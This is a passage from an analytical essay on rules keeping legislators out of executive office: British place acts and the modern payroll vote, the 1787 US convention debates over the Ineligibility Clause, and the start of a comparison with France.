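Parliament changed its mind about excluding all the great officers of state. *The treasury*, a history of the department, explains that people soon saw the disadvantages. Calabresi and Larsen cite the legal historian William Holdsworth, who suggested that members reconsidered once they felt secure against the Crown.

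The debates of 1694 show how having ministers as members helped the House get information. A week before the argument over the veto, members were trying to find out whether ministers had warned the English admirals that the French fleet had left Brest. They asked the King to let the privy counsellors among them tell the House what they knew. In February Sir John Trenchard, a secretary of state and a member, gave the House a written account. Under the total ban, he could not have been a member. The Commons might still have summoned him, but as an outsider with no duty to attend from day to day.

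### The compromise of 1705 to 1707

When Parliament reopened the question in 1705, the Tories tried to keep the total ban and narrowly lost. The Whigs expected to do well under the Hanoverian kings and wanted them to have a strong government. The Commons passed a Whig scheme that would have admitted at most 40 placemen, from a list of permitted offices. The Lords substituted a list of forbidden offices, and Tories in the Commons lengthened it. Their additions included every office created after 25 October 1705.

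Switching from a permitted list to a forbidden one changed the default for unlisted posts. Under a permitted list, a member who took one would have lost his seat for good, whereas under a forbidden list he could hold the post and keep his seat if his voters agreed. The Tory date partly restored the stricter default by stopping a king from inventing posts to reward his supporters.

Parliament re-enacted the settlement in 1707, after the union with Scotland. From then on, the effect of an appointment on a member depended on the kind of post.

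| Post accepted by a member | Effect on his seat |
|---|---|
| Office created after 25 October 1705, or on the forbidden list | He lost it, and could not sit while he held the office |
| Most older offices, including the main ministries | He lost it, but could win it back at a by-election and keep the office |
| Commission in the army or navy | None |

The rule for older offices revived the Lords' exception of 1694, letting voters judge whether their member could serve both them and the King. A member who already held such an office when he won a general election did not have to stand again, because his voters had known about it.

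In practice voters almost never objected. Ministers lost only 8 of 393 of these by-elections between 1715 and 1754, and 3 of 460 between 1754 and 1790. By convention the opposition did not put up a candidate. About 80 per cent of the by-elections took place in constituencies with fewer than 500 voters, which were cheap to manage and made up only around 60 per cent of all constituencies. A minister who feared his own voters could often move to a safer seat. The compromise kept ministers in the Commons, as the Whigs wanted, but did little to restrain the Crown, because it relied on voters to enforce it and a small electorate under a local patron was in no position to refuse the King's candidate.

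The ban on new offices had more force but was more awkward. Whenever a later government created a ministry, Parliament had to pass an exemption before the new minister could sit in the Commons.

### What the division lists show

It is hard to tell whether placemen voted as they were told, because the Commons published no official record of how each member voted in this period. Historians rely on division lists, which name the members on each side of a vote or sort them by allegiance. Politicians often compiled these lists for their own use.

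*Political Party Representation and Electoral Politics in England and Wales, 1690-1747* (Dan Bogart, 2014) reviews studies of lists showing which side members of parliament took. David Hayton found that about 54 per cent of members always took the same side in 12 lists on issues that divided the court from its "country" critics, who wanted to check the government's spending and patronage. In 24 lists on party questions from 1696 to 1714, he found that 62 per cent did. Geoffrey Holmes found that only 8 per cent of members labelled Whig or Tory ever broke with their party in 10 lists from 1702 to 1714. John Owen found that 28 per cent of Whigs voted against the Whig ministry at least once between 1730 and 1747.

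These figures suggest that party predicted votes better than attachment to the court did, at least under Queen Anne. They don't rule out that places bought votes, because they cover members in general or members of one party, and none separates the placemen from everyone else. A fifth of the House could have voted as a block while the other members wavered, and the average would still look mediocre.

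The lists have their own faults. Some compilers let their own views influence the lists or put members on the wrong side, and opponents of a bill sometimes published a list to embarrass its supporters before an election. The lists also tend to cover controversial votes, but the court may have gained most from placemen on dull evenings when few other members came.

Even with a perfect record, it would be hard to tell whether posts made members loyal. If the court appointed members who already agreed with it and dismissed those who rebelled, placemen would look loyal even if the salary had changed no one's mind. A better test would compare each member's votes before and after his appointment. Calabresi and Larsen have no doubt that patronage led members to disregard their voters, but they rely mainly on historians and on opposition writers of the day, who had a political motive to make that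 claim.

### Taking away the gifts in 1742 and 1782

Sir Robert Walpole, the leading minister from 1721, kept a Whig majority in the Commons for two decades. Bogart describes how Walpole courted a new group of Whigs with government offices and other perks. Soon after Walpole fell in 1742, Parliament passed a Place Act. Starting with the next Parliament, it excluded from the Commons the commissioners who ran the navy's supplies, along with deputies and clerks in departments such as the Treasury and the Admiralty. It exempted a few senior figures, such as the secretaries to the Treasury.

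The act sorted offices by the work they involved. Someone who answered to the Commons for a department could keep both office and seat, while someone who worked under them had to choose between the two. This suited the problem much better than the 1705 test, which went by an office's age, because a clerk in the Commons contributed a vote but very little information. Modern Britain draws nearly the same line between ministers and civil servants.

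Complaints about royal influence grew again during the American war. In 1780 the Commons resolved, by 233 votes to 215, that the influence of the Crown "has increased, is increasing, and ought to be diminished". Two years later the Marquess of Rockingham's new ministry carried three acts to reduce it. Clerke's Act excluded government contractors from the Commons. Crewe's Act took the vote away from customs and excise officers, who might otherwise help elect the government's candidates. Burke's Act abolished a number of posts, including one of the secretaryships of state.

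Contractors held no office, so the older rules had missed them, but a member who sold rum to the army depended on the minister as much as any salaried clerk did. Burke's approach went furthest, because a minister can't promise an abolished office even to a member who is willing to leave Parliament.

### The end of ministerial by-elections

By the middle of the nineteenth century, governments depended on the confidence of the Commons, and hardly anyone still worried that ministers would serve the monarch against Parliament. The by-election rule had lost its original purpose, but its defenders now valued it as a way for voters to judge the government between general elections.

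Elections had also become riskier for ministers. They lost 12 of the 54 contested ministerial by-elections between 1832 and 1868, although 86 per cent of these by-elections between 1832 and 1886 were uncontested. In 1869, as a backbencher, William Harcourt attacked a bill to abolish the re-election rule, arguing that ministers would then come to power through personal connections without voters having a say. When he became Home Secretary in 1880, he had to fight his Oxford seat again. He complained that he ought to be considering London's water supply, but was "kept here by the cheap distribution of more or less beer in Oxford". He lost, and was then elected unopposed in Derby.

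Few defeated ministers were out of parliament for long. Winston Churchill lost in Manchester in 1908 and soon won in Dundee. But Charles Masterman, who joined the cabinet in February 1914, lost two by-elections by May and resigned the following year when his party offered him a third contest. So the penalty for a defeated minister depended mostly on whether his party had a safe seat to spare.

Parliament abolished the rule in stages. From 1867 a minister who moved from one ministerial post to another did not have to stand again. Wartime acts suspended the requirement in 1915 and 1916, and an act of 1919 removed it for the nine months after a general election. In 1926 a Conservative backbencher, Christopher Clayton, introduced a bill to end it entirely, and the bill passed by 143 votes to 74.

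Canada had inherited the rule, and in the same year Arthur Meighen found a way around it. He led a minority government and could not do without his ministers' votes while they fought by-elections, so he made them "acting ministers" instead. The Canadian House of Commons censured his government, which soon fell. When a rule applies on appointment to an office, a government can try to avoid it by having people do the work without appointing them.

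### A list of posts and a ceiling of 95

After 1926 the law still excluded people with an "office of profit under the Crown", subject to two centuries of exceptions. The state had meanwhile acquired thousands of boards, tribunals and public corporations, so an MP could break the rule without knowing it. The House of Commons Disqualification Act 1957 replaced the general test with categories, such as civil servants, police officers and full-time members of the armed forces, and a schedule naming individual posts. The House of Commons Disqualification Act 1975 replaced the 1957 Act but kept its design. MPs can now check whether a post is disqualifying before accepting it, though somebody has to keep the schedule up to date.

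Ministers are exempt from disqualification, but only up to a limit. Section 2 of the 1975 Act allows at most 95 holders of ministerial office to sit and vote in the Commons at once. If a prime minister appoints a ninety-sixth, the new minister may not sit or vote until the number falls, but the existing 95 may continue to do so. Enforcing the limit requires no trial or by-election, and a prime minister cannot gain a vote by exceeding it.

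The ceiling of 95 ministers is 14.6 per cent of the 650-member Commons. The 40 placemen of the abandoned Whig scheme would have made up 7.8 per cent of a House of 513. The 1957 Act allowed 70 ministers in a House of 630, or 11.1 per cent.

A fixed limit on the number of ministers in the Commons also lets them hold a larger share of seats if the House shrinks. In 2010 the government was planning to cut the Commons to 600 seats, which would have raised the maximum share to 15.8 per cent. In response, Charles Walker, a Conservative member, proposed a clause that would have lowered the limit at least in proportion to any fall in the number of constituencies below 650. The text is on Parallel Parliament, a site that republishes debates. Parliament did not adopt the clause. A limit set as a percentage of seats would avoid the problem.

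The limit on ministers in the Commons is still 95 in late 2026. The Ministerial Salaries (Amendment) Act raised the maximum number of paid ministers from 109 to 120, but the Cabinet Office's *Ministerial Salaries (Amendment) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026) confirm that it left the Commons limit unchanged. The Act received royal assent on 29 April 2026, according to Westminster Brief's *Ministerial Salaries (Amendment) Act 2026* (2026). Every government since 2010 had appointed more than 109 ministers, about 120 on average, and the extra ministers worked unpaid.

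The commentator Eliot Wilson, in *Britain's problem isn't too few ministers, it's too much government*, objected that the change would put even more ministers on the payroll. The act can't increase the number of ministers in the Commons, which is capped at 95, so at least 25 of the 120 salaries must go to members of the House of Lords or stay unused, compared with 14 before. It has a slight effect on patronage, because a paid minister has more to lose by resigning, but only about two ministers in the Commons had been without a ministerial salary. In March 2026 the most junior ministers there claimed £22,375 a year on top of their pay as members.

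### An office of profit as a way out

The old rule that accepting certain Crown offices vacates a seat also survives as a way to resign, a use its inventors never intended. In 1624 the Commons resolved that a member, once elected, could not give up his seat, and in theory that is still the position. A member who wants to leave therefore asks for one of these offices.

The usual choice is the stewardship of the Chiltern Hundreds, three old districts in Buckinghamshire, alternating with the stewardship of the Manor of Northstead in Yorkshire. Neither has any pay or duties. The member applies to the Chancellor of the Exchequer, who signs the appointment, which vacates the seat. John Pitt first used the device in 1751 because he wanted to move from Wareham to Dorchester and could not stand for one seat while holding the other. Under the 1975 Act, the two stewardships disqualify a member only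 for the purpose of vacating a seat, so the former member can stand again straight away.

The Commons wrote the rule to protect its members from the Crown's gifts, but those members came to need a Crown appointment in order to resign. The Chancellor can in theory refuse to make the appointment, and last did so in 1842, when Viscount Chelsea wanted to resign as part of a deal to end an investigation into election bribery. When the Irish republican Gerry Adams sent a resignation letter in 2011 without asking for a Crown office, the Treasury treated the letter as a request and appointed him anyway. He rejected the title but still lost his seat. Drafters who make loss of a seat automatic should therefore expect someone to break the rule on purpose in order to leave, and should provide an ordinary way to resign.

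### Bagehot's case for joining cabinet and parliament

In *The English Constitution* (1867), Walter Bagehot, the editor of *The Economist*, gave the best-known defence of having ministers in parliament. He thought the "efficient secret" of the system was "the close union, the nearly complete fusion, of the executive and legislative powers". He called the cabinet "a hyphen which joins, a buckle which fastens" the two.

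Bagehot argued by comparison with the United States, where he thought the legislature could refuse the executive the laws it needed without ever having to govern with the result. In Britain, ministers who asked for a law had to justify it to the House, and a House that refused it had to find another government. Debates also mattered more in Britain because a vote could bring down a ministry, which gave the public a reason to follow them. Parliament could also change leaders in an emergency, as it did when it replaced Lord Aberdeen with Lord Palmerston during the Crimean War, whereas a president stays until his term ends.

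Bagehot's argument is much stronger against the total ban of 1701 than against the place bills' complaint about minor officials. It requires the heads of departments to sit in the Commons, but gives no reason to have many junior post-holders there. It even gives a reason to keep them few, since the fusion works because the House can dismiss the cabinet, and that becomes harder as more members of the House work for the cabinet.

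### The payroll vote

Modern critics say that this has already happened, and they call the members concerned the "payroll vote". *Payroll vote*, an explainer by the Institute for Government, a London think tank, defines them as members who must support the government or resign their posts. They include ministers and parliamentary private secretaries, who are members acting as unpaid aides to ministers. The aides are not ministers, so the ceiling of 95 does not apply to them, and no other law limits their number. The institute counted 55 aides in November 2025, then a record, and 61 in July 2026.

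With all 95 ministerial places in the Commons filled, ministers and their aides made up a payroll vote of 156, or 24 per cent of the House. Ministers and aides numbered 101 in 1960, and in December 1994 the Prime Minister told Parliament that they made up 19 per cent of members (Hansard, 1994).

| Period | Members tied to the government by a post | Share of the Commons |
|---|---|---|
| 1690s | About 100 placemen | 19% |
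| 1960 | 101 ministers and aides | 16% |
| 1994 | Ministers and aides | 19% |
| July 2026 | 156 ministers and aides | 24% |

So the government now has a larger share of the House under obligation than William III did. The obligation is also more explicit, because the ministerial code binds both ministers and aides. The comparison is imperfect, since many placemen had little to do with governing, and today's ministers owe their posts to a prime minister whom the Commons can remove. But the obligation to vote with the government makes removal harder. If a governing party has 340 members facing 310 opponents, it loses by 326 votes to 324 when 16 of its members, fewer than 5 per cent, switch sides. If 156 of the 340 must vote with the government or give up their posts, the 16 will normally have to come from the other 184, almost 9 per cent of that group.

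Holders of some posts are expected to be loyal to the government but have no formal duty to be. Recent prime ministers have made members unpaid trade envoys, who promote British exports to particular countries. Three Labour members lost these roles in July 2025 after voting against the government on a welfare bill. The Institute for Government estimated that the wider payroll vote, which includes such posts, reached 171 members in August 2025. Other members hope for promotion, and nobody can count them, which was also true in the 1690s.

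Defenders reply that modern government is too complicated for fewer ministers, and that ministers who could vote against their own government would leave voters unsure whom to blame. In 2010 a Commons committee doubted that so many ministers were needed. According to UK Parliament's summary of its report, *Too many ministers, says Public Administration Committee* (2010), Britain then had 119 ministers, whereas only 81 had been enough around 1950 to create the welfare state, nationalise major industries and administer an empire. The argument about blame is sound for ministers but hardly justifies the aides, who run nothing that voters could hold them responsible for.

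The committee wanted to limit the payroll vote to 15 per cent of the Commons, or 98 members. With 95 ministers in the House, that would leave room for three aides. No government has accepted the limit. The 1975 Act limits only the number of ministers, so a prime minister who already has 95 in the Commons can still bind another member's vote by making that member an aide. A limit on the number of members obliged to vote with the government would cover both ministers and aides, whatever their posts were called and whether or not they were paid.

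## Barring legislators from executive office: the United States clause

A member of Congress who accepts a federal office has to leave Congress. A British prime minister, by contrast, can have more than 150 members of the Commons tied to the government by a post. The delegates who wrote the American rule in Philadelphia in 1787 nearly adopted a much stricter one, and they argued for much of the summer about whether a legislator should be able to take an office even after resigning.

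### Mason's strict bar and Madison's middle course

The draft that the convention debated in June barred members of the national legislature from any state or national office while they served, and from national offices for a year afterward. George Mason of Virginia, with the House of Commons in mind, called the ban "the corner-stone on which our liberties depend". On 22 June he said that he admired much of the British constitution but detested its corruption, which he thought reached every town and village in the kingdom.

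Calabresi and Larsen apply that praise to the clause in today's Constitution, but Mason was defending a much broader rule. The speeches are easy to misread because, until September, the delegates used the word "ineligible" both for rules that a legislator could escape by resigning and for rules that still applied after resignation.

Mason's opponents thought that a government might need some of what he called corruption. Alexander Hamilton cited the philosopher David Hume, who held that royal patronage helped keep the British constitution in balance. Nathaniel Gorham of Massachusetts warned that nobody knew how Britain would fare without that patronage. Others worried that a ban would make it harder to recruit legislators, because ambitious people then made their careers in state government, and a seat in a distant national legislature was hard work for little pay.

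As James Madison recorded in *Saturday, June 23*, he proposed a compromise that would bar members only from offices that the legislature had created, or whose pay it had raised, during their service. The bar would last until a year after they left. He thought that creating needless offices and raising salaries were the most common abuses, and that the chance of appointment to an existing office would encourage good people to serve. In Virginia, he said, the best citizens were so reluctant to enter the legislature that unfit people got in.

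Mason replied that Virginia's legislature had shown shameful partiality to its own members. He added that encouraging virtue by this kind of venality was an idea that "at least had the merit of being new". Roger Sherman of Connecticut pointed out that members could evade the compromise. Congress could create an embassy at a new court and move an existing ambassador there, leaving his old post open for a favoured member. The compromise would not bar this appointment, because the old post would be neither new nor better paid.

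Madison's motion lost by eight states to two, and his own state voted against it. The delegates then voted eight to two to bar members from any national office during their term, but rejected, by six to four, extending the ban for a year afterward. Mason wanted the extra year because a member could otherwise resign early, or bargain for an office to be ready when his term ended. Hamilton thought such evasions were unavoidable, since a friend could hold the office for a year and then make way for the former member.

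Madison's account of his own reasoning may not be fully reliable. Hazzard (2019), in *23 June*, reports the historian Mary Sarah Bilder's view that Madison later replaced several sheets of his notes from this period, including one with his remarks on this question. Her main evidence is that the paper differs from that of the surrounding pages. If she is right, he may have improved his speech afterwards. The record of the votes is more reliable, because the convention kept its own journal.

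### Pinckney's motion and the tied vote

By August the draft barred representatives from national office during their elected terms, and senators until a year after theirs. According to Madison's notes for 14 August, Charles Pinckney of South Carolina objected that the ban degraded people whom the voters had just trusted and would stop the legislature from attracting the ablest candidates. He hoped the Senate would become "a school of public ministers, a nursery of statesmen".

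Pinckney proposed a pure incompatibility rule. A member of Congress could accept a paid national office but would lose the seat by doing so.

Elbridge Gerry of Massachusetts predicted that senators with the power to appoint ambassadors would multiply embassies for their own benefit, according to Concordia University Irvine's *Tuesday August 14 1787*. Picking up the nursery metaphor, he said he was not fond enough of such "productions" to want nurseries for them. The delegates postponed the question until they had settled the Senate's powers.

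On 1 September a committee under David Brearley of New Jersey reported a text with two parts. Members could not take any civil office during the term for which they were chosen, and no officeholder could be a member. Two days later Rufus King of Massachusetts moved to limit the first part to offices created during the member's term. The states divided five to five, so the motion failed. Hugh Williamson of North Carolina then proposed to cover both offices created and offices whose pay was raised during the term, and the states approved this five to four.

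The Heritage Foundation's *The Ineligibility Clause* says the tie vote defeated King's motion, but the foundation's essay on the companion rule says it defeated the committee's whole proposal. The first account fits the next step better, because Williamson's motion amended the committee's text and left its second part unchanged.

| Proposal in 1787 | Keep the seat and take an office | Resign and take an existing office | Resign and take a new or better-paid office |
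|---|---|---|---|
| Draft debated in June | No | Only after a year | Only after a year |
| Madison, 23 June | Yes, if the office is an existing one | Yes | Only after a year |
| Pinckney, 14 August | No, if the office is paid | Yes | Yes |
| Committee, 1 September | No | Only when the term ends | Only when the term ends |
| Text adopted on 3 September | No | Yes | Only when the term ends |

The adopted text combines Pinckney's incompatibility rule with a version of Madison's narrower bar, although the convention had voted Madison's down in June and set Pinckney's aside in August. Under Madison's wording alone, a senator could have sat in the cabinet as long as the post was not newly created. Pinckney's rule alone would have let a senator vote to create a well-paid office and resign the next day to fill it.

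### Lifting a bar by lowering a salary

The ineligibility rule delayed one of George Washington's Supreme Court nominations in his first term. William Paterson had left the Senate in 1790 to become governor of New Jersey, but the term he had won ran until 3 March 1793, and Congress had created the Court's judgeships during it. Washington nominated him on 27 February 1793, declared the nomination void the next day, and resubmitted it on 4 March.

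A president could easily wait a few days for a nominee to become eligible, but would lose the nominee if the wait were several years. In 1973 Richard Nixon wanted William Saxbe, a senator from Ohio, as attorney general. The attorney general's pay had gone up in 1969, during the Senate term Saxbe began that January. Robert Bork, the acting attorney general, told Congress that it could remove the problem by cutting the salary back to its earlier level. He argued that the rule existed to stop members from expecting to gain by a raise, and that someone who had to accept the old salary would expect no gain. Congress cut the pay and the Senate confirmed Saxbe, and people have called the device the Saxbe fix ever since.

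Government lawyers have disagreed about whether the fix satisfies the rule. In 1987 the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that the fix ignored the rule's plain language. The Constitution refers to pay that "shall have been encreased" during the member's term, and a later cut doesn't undo the fact of the increase. The opinion ruled out Senator Orrin Hatch, whom Ronald Reagan was considering for the Supreme Court. In 1993 the government nonetheless used the fix to make Senator Lloyd Bentsen secretary of the treasury. The Office reversed itself in 2009, after Congress had cut the secretary of state's pay so that Hillary Clinton could take the job. It reasoned that a rise followed by an equal cut left the pay unchanged "on net". It also counted at least seven occasions since the Civil War when Congress had rolled back a salary and a member had then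 taken the office.

Which opinion is right depends on the rule's purpose. If the rule is meant only to stop members from enriching themselves, the fix largely preserves that purpose. If it is also meant to limit how many attractive posts a president can offer legislators, as the 1987 opinion held, the fix defeats that purpose, because few senators would decline to become secretary of state over a few thousand dollars. The fix is also open to abuse. The Office thought Congress could restore the higher salary once the appointment was complete, and the Heritage Foundation asks whether a single statute could both cut the pay and schedule its return.

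Careless drafting is part of the reason the workaround is needed. Clinton's problem was a cost-of-living adjustment, which wasn't intended to enrich a future secretary of state. A rule that ignored general adjustments for inflation would require the workaround less often. Cutting the salary can't help with a newly created office, because the clause bars that appointment whatever the salary.

The meaning of "emoluments", which covers every kind of financial benefit from an office, has also been disputed. In March 1937 Congress let Supreme Court justices retire on full pay, and in August Senator Hugo Black joined the Court. Franklin Roosevelt's administration saw no violation, but some senators disagreed. A later scholar argued that the pension was best understood as an increase in emoluments. Another replied that Black could not draw it until he was seventy, long after his Senate term.

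### Corruption and the separation of powers

The Heritage Foundation shares Calabresi and Larsen's view that the rule came more from a fear of corruption than from the theory of separated powers. Their best evidence is the Articles of Confederation, the agreement under which the states governed jointly before the Constitution. The Articles barred a delegate to Congress from any national office that paid him or "another for his benefit". Congress was the only permanent branch of that government, so there were no separate branches for this earlier rule to keep apart.

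Congress then had no king or president to guard against. It made appointments itself, and the danger was that delegates would give one another jobs. Members of the colonial assemblies had faced the same temptation. The lower house in Massachusetts commonly chose one of its own members as its paid clerk, and Samuel Adams held both positions for several years.

"Corruption" covered two abuses, and the 1787 Constitution has a rule against each. The incompatibility rule stops a president from keeping paid supporters in Congress, and the ineligibility rule stops members from voting to create a job and then taking it.

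The early state constitutions mostly support the corruption reading. New Jersey's 1776 constitution kept holders of paid posts out of the assembly to preserve it "from all suspicion of corruption". Pennsylvania's, adopted the same year, cast doubt on the need for any profitable offices, since they made people dependent and servile. North Carolina, Maryland and Delaware excluded certain government contractors, six years before Britain did. Only Virginia phrased its ban in terms of separate departments. The only executive officer New York excluded was the state treasurer, and South Carolina at first copied the British practice of letting voters re-elect a member who had accepted a post.

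States didn't always enforce these rules. Pennsylvania's legislators commonly served as county treasurers despite one of the strongest bans in the country, and one man in Massachusetts reportedly held six executive posts at once. Calabresi and Larsen suspect that Virginia's rule also went unenforced, which would explain why Madison could treat the lure of office as a normal part of political life there.

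Calabresi and Larsen have a strong case about what the delegates said. Gerry was the only speaker in these debates to mention keeping the three branches distinct, and his colleagues ignored the remark. But Calabresi and Larsen overstate the contrast between preventing corruption and separating powers. The corruption that most delegates feared was a president controlling Congress, and preventing one branch from controlling another is a large part of what people want from the separation of powers. The final text also dropped the condition about pay that appeared in the Articles and in Pinckney's motion, so it covers unpaid offices. The delegates would have had no reason to cover those if they had worried only about salaries.

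A Senate committee under Thomas Benton later treated the two purposes as one. In its *Select Committee Report on Amendment to Constitution* (1826), the committee reasoned that the Constitution kept officeholders out of Congress so that the people who run each branch would be free from the influence of those who run the others.

### A grade of C+

Calabresi and Larsen grade the incompatibility rule C+ as a defence against patronage. They partly credit it for the fact that few people now enter Congress mainly to get rich from an executive post. They also point out that a member offered such a post has to weigh the offer against losing a seat and the seniority that goes with it.

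The data suggest that former members of Congress are seldom appointed to executive office. One survey covered 1,567 appointments to senior executive posts from Franklin Roosevelt's presidency to Lyndon Johnson's. Former members of Congress filled about 94 of them, or 6 per cent. They were more common near the top, making up 16 per cent of cabinet secretaries but only 1 per cent of deputy agency administrators. Another study followed 357 representatives who left the House between 1966 and 1974, of whom four went to executive offices and three became federal judges.

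During ratification, Madison told Virginia's convention that a member's chance of an office was too remote to tempt him from his duty, and four in 357 is remote. Luther Martin of Maryland had already objected that a member would trade his votes for the office before he received it. His successor would arrive just as eager for one, so Martin compared the rule to driving away flies that had fed to make room for "those that were hungry".

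Benton's committee added that office hunters could be as dangerous as officeholders, because several members might pursue the same post and all would try to please the president. If ten senators hope for one embassy, the appointment figures will count only the one who gets it, not the nine others who may have changed their votes. The committee also noted that Madison's side had assumed vacancies would be rare, but the first Congress had since accepted that a president could dismiss officials without the Senate's consent, and so could create a vacancy whenever he wanted one.

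The committee wanted to bar members of Congress from any civil office until the end of the presidential term in which they had served. The House had earlier voted 71 to 40 for a similar amendment, three votes short of the necessary two-thirds. Members proposed more than thirty amendments of this kind between 1789 and 1850, and Congress approved none.

Calabresi and Larsen admit that nobody can measure how far the hope of office changes votes, so their grade is a judgement that the figures cannot prove. It also seems a little harsh, because although the rule doesn't stop a president from tempting members with office, it does stop him from keeping their votes in Congress once he appoints them. A British minister keeps voting with the government while in office, but an American senator who becomes a secretary gives up her vote and can regain it only by leaving the cabinet and winning another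 election. Her successor in the Senate owes the president nothing for her appointment.

Their figures end in 1994, but members of Congress still leave for the executive branch. Marco Rubio gave up his Senate seat in January 2025 to become secretary of state, as Hillary Clinton had in 2009.

### Sons, brothers and spouses

Rufus King had warned on 23 June that a member who could not take an office himself would use the same means to get one "for his son, his brother, or any other object of his partiality". He argued that the ban would therefore keep able legislators out of office without preventing the intrigue. Gerry replied that people go to greater lengths for themselves than for their relatives. Both were probably right, but King's prediction is much easier to document.

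In *Commentaries on the Constitution* (1833), the Supreme Court justice Joseph Story thought that legislators could evade a general disqualification by letting patronage go quietly to a trusted friend or a favourite child. He had little faith in such provisions and trusted elections and good character more.

Calabresi and Larsen name more than twenty spouses of members of Congress who held executive or judicial posts under Reagan, George H. W. Bush and Bill Clinton. Elizabeth Dole, the wife of Senator Robert Dole, was secretary of transportation under Reagan and secretary of labor under Bush. Lynn Martin's husband became a federal judge while she sat in the House. Sharon Percy Rockefeller, whose father and husband served in the Senate, headed the Corporation for Public Broadcasting and once said, "I've never had difficulty getting an appointment." By the spring of 1993, 118 former Democratic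 congressional aides were also working in Clinton's administration.

It is hard to tell how many of these appointments were favours. Linda Daschle became deputy head of the Federal Aviation Administration in 1993, the year her husband, Senator Tom Daschle, cast a key vote for Clinton's budget, but he may well have voted that way anyway. When Janet Reno, the attorney general, first heard that the White House wanted Anne Bingaman to run antitrust enforcement, she thought it was "pushing a senator's wife on me", but she later came to see how able Bingaman was. Calabresi and Larsen call their evidence anecdotal and stress that many of these people were well qualified. When both members of a couple work in Washington, both will often work for the government, and nobody has counted the equally qualified people without a spouse in Congress who were passed over.

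The phrase "another for his benefit" in the Articles of Confederation might have helped. Calabresi and Larsen presume that it would have covered spouses, friends and staff. Pinckney's motion of 14 August repeated the idea, but the committee's text of 1 September left it out. Read literally, the phrase would cover a brother who passed his salary on to the member, as Hamilton's obliging friend might have done, but it is much less clear whether it would cover a wife who earned her own salary. A ban that covered her would make her give up a career because of her husband's election, so a drafter might prefer to require members to disclose a relative's appointment and abstain from votes that affect it.

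### Why cabinet members stay out of Congress

Because the clause keeps cabinet members out of Congress, they cannot introduce the government's bills there, defend them in debate or lead a majority. Calabresi and Larsen believe this "almost single handedly" prevented parliamentary government in the United States. Nobody at Philadelphia seems to have planned this effect, and the delegates could hardly have foreseen it, since the British system in which the cabinet depends on the Commons took its full form only after 1832.

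Calabresi and Larsen argue that without the clause, powerful members of Congress would have demanded cabinet posts in return for the votes a president needs to pass his programme. A president who refused would have seen his bills fail, and before long the chairman of the armed services committee would also have been running the military. They describe the committees that now supervise each department as the "stunted growths" of ministries that would have taken over the departments if the clause had allowed it.

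The capture of the cabinet is plausible, but the larger claim goes too far. Calabresi and Larsen mention in a footnote that Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden prohibit ministers from sitting in parliament, yet political scientists class these governments as parliamentary. Ministers there can take part in debate and are accountable to parliament. The greater obstacle to parliamentary government in America is that voters choose the president separately for a fixed term, and Congress cannot remove him for losing its confidence. Calabresi and Larsen acknowledge that this is the usual explanation.

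Story thought the separation had a drawback, because department heads had to leave their measures to members of Congress who might understand them poorly or not care whether they passed. The executive would then rely on private meetings and quiet favours, and could lead Congress while seeming to follow it, so the public would never know whom to blame. He also thought that department heads who had to face the House would need to be more capable, because a secretary who only signed papers could hide his incompetence behind his subordinates.

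### Cutler's case for repeal

In the 1980s Lloyd Cutler, who had been Jimmy Carter's White House counsel and would later be Bill Clinton's, revived a version of the complaint. He helped lead the Committee on the Constitutional System, a group of politicians, lawyers and scholars that wanted to bring Congress and the president closer together. As Calabresi and Larsen report the argument, voters choose a president for a programme, but the president has no reliable way to get it through Congress. Margaret Thatcher could count on passing hers after she won in 1979, whereas members of Congress owe a president little and may defeat his bills or change them beyond recognition.

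The group considered several remedies, including letting members of Congress serve in the cabinet. Cutler put forward, without quite endorsing it, an amendment that would permit or require a president to choose half the cabinet from his own party's members of Congress. Another version would have opened 25 to 50 executive offices to sitting members, with 4 to 25 members serving at once. Supporters expected more trust between the branches and a shared sense of responsibility. They also thought the risk was small, since presidents already avoided the clause by appointing legislators' cronies.

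Calabresi and Larsen reply first that divided government does less damage than the reformers suppose. They cite the political scientist David Mayhew, who examined 267 major laws passed between 1947 and 1990 and found that Congress produced them at about the same rate whether or not one party controlled both branches. Carter achieved little despite his party's large majorities in Congress. This evidence weakens Cutler's diagnosis, but it is only indirect evidence about his remedy, because members of Congress could not sit in the cabinet at any time in the period Mayhew studied. Mayhew's count also leaves out needed laws that failed to pass.

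Their second reply is that repeal would weaken the president, whom Cutler wanted to help. Once presidents were allowed to appoint members of Congress, they would soon be pressed to appoint the most powerful ones. Suppose the chair of the Senate's finance committee becomes secretary of the treasury and keeps her seat. If she ignored the president's tax policy, he could in theory dismiss her, but he would probably put up with her because she would return to the committee that decides whether his tax bill survives. She would also have to choose between the country's interests and her state's. Voters in states without a cabinet member would have less influence over the government.

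Britain seems to contradict this prediction, since posts there bind members to the government. But a British prime minister can dismiss a minister who rebels, threaten an election and influence who may stand for the party. A US senator who chairs the Finance Committee has a six-year term, and the president can neither shorten it nor keep her off the ballot. Calabresi and Larsen are therefore probably right about senior senators. They are less convincing about junior members of the House, who have no committee to run and would face voters within two years. An amendment limited to them might give a president useful allies, but it would also recreate the placemen whom Mason feared.

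In 1833 Story had suggested the smaller change of giving department heads nonvoting seats in the House, like those of territorial delegates, so that they could explain their measures and answer for them in public. Calabresi and Larsen object to the modern version of this idea on similar grounds, but less strongly, because a secretary without a vote could not add to the president's majority and would not keep a seat in Congress if he dismissed her.

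## Deciding what happens to a minister's seat: France, Greece and Somalia

A parliamentary government stays in office only while a majority in parliament supports it, and it usually picks most of its ministers from that majority. If a rule bars ministers from parliament, the government loses a vote each time it appoints one of its supporters there, unless the law lets someone else cast that vote. The United States could ignore this problem, because Congress cannot remove a president for losing its confidence.

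Suppose a parliament has 100 seats, the governing party holds 54, and ten of its members become ministers. The law can take their seats away permanently and require by-elections. It can give each seat to a substitute until the minister returns. Or it can suspend the ministers, who keep their seats but cannot vote and are not replaced.

| Fate of the ten seats | Votes for and against the government | A minister who leaves office |
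|---|---|---|
| Permanent loss, then by-elections | 44 to 46 at first, then up to the voters | Has to win a seat again |
| Temporary substitute | 54 to 46 | Returns to the old seat |
| Suspension | 44 to 46 throughout | Returns to the old seat |

Suspension is simple, but here it turns a majority of eight into a minority of two. Britain uses it only for ministers above the ceiling of 95. If a minister loses the seat permanently, the government need not lose votes as long as a successor is ready to take over. France began with this version in 1958.

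### Why France put its ministers out of parliament

Article 23 of the French constitution of 1958 bars members of the government from sitting in parliament, as *Titre III et titre IV de la Constitution de 1958* sets out. It also bars them from public employment and professional work. This was a sharp break, because French ministers had usually sat in parliament since 1814.

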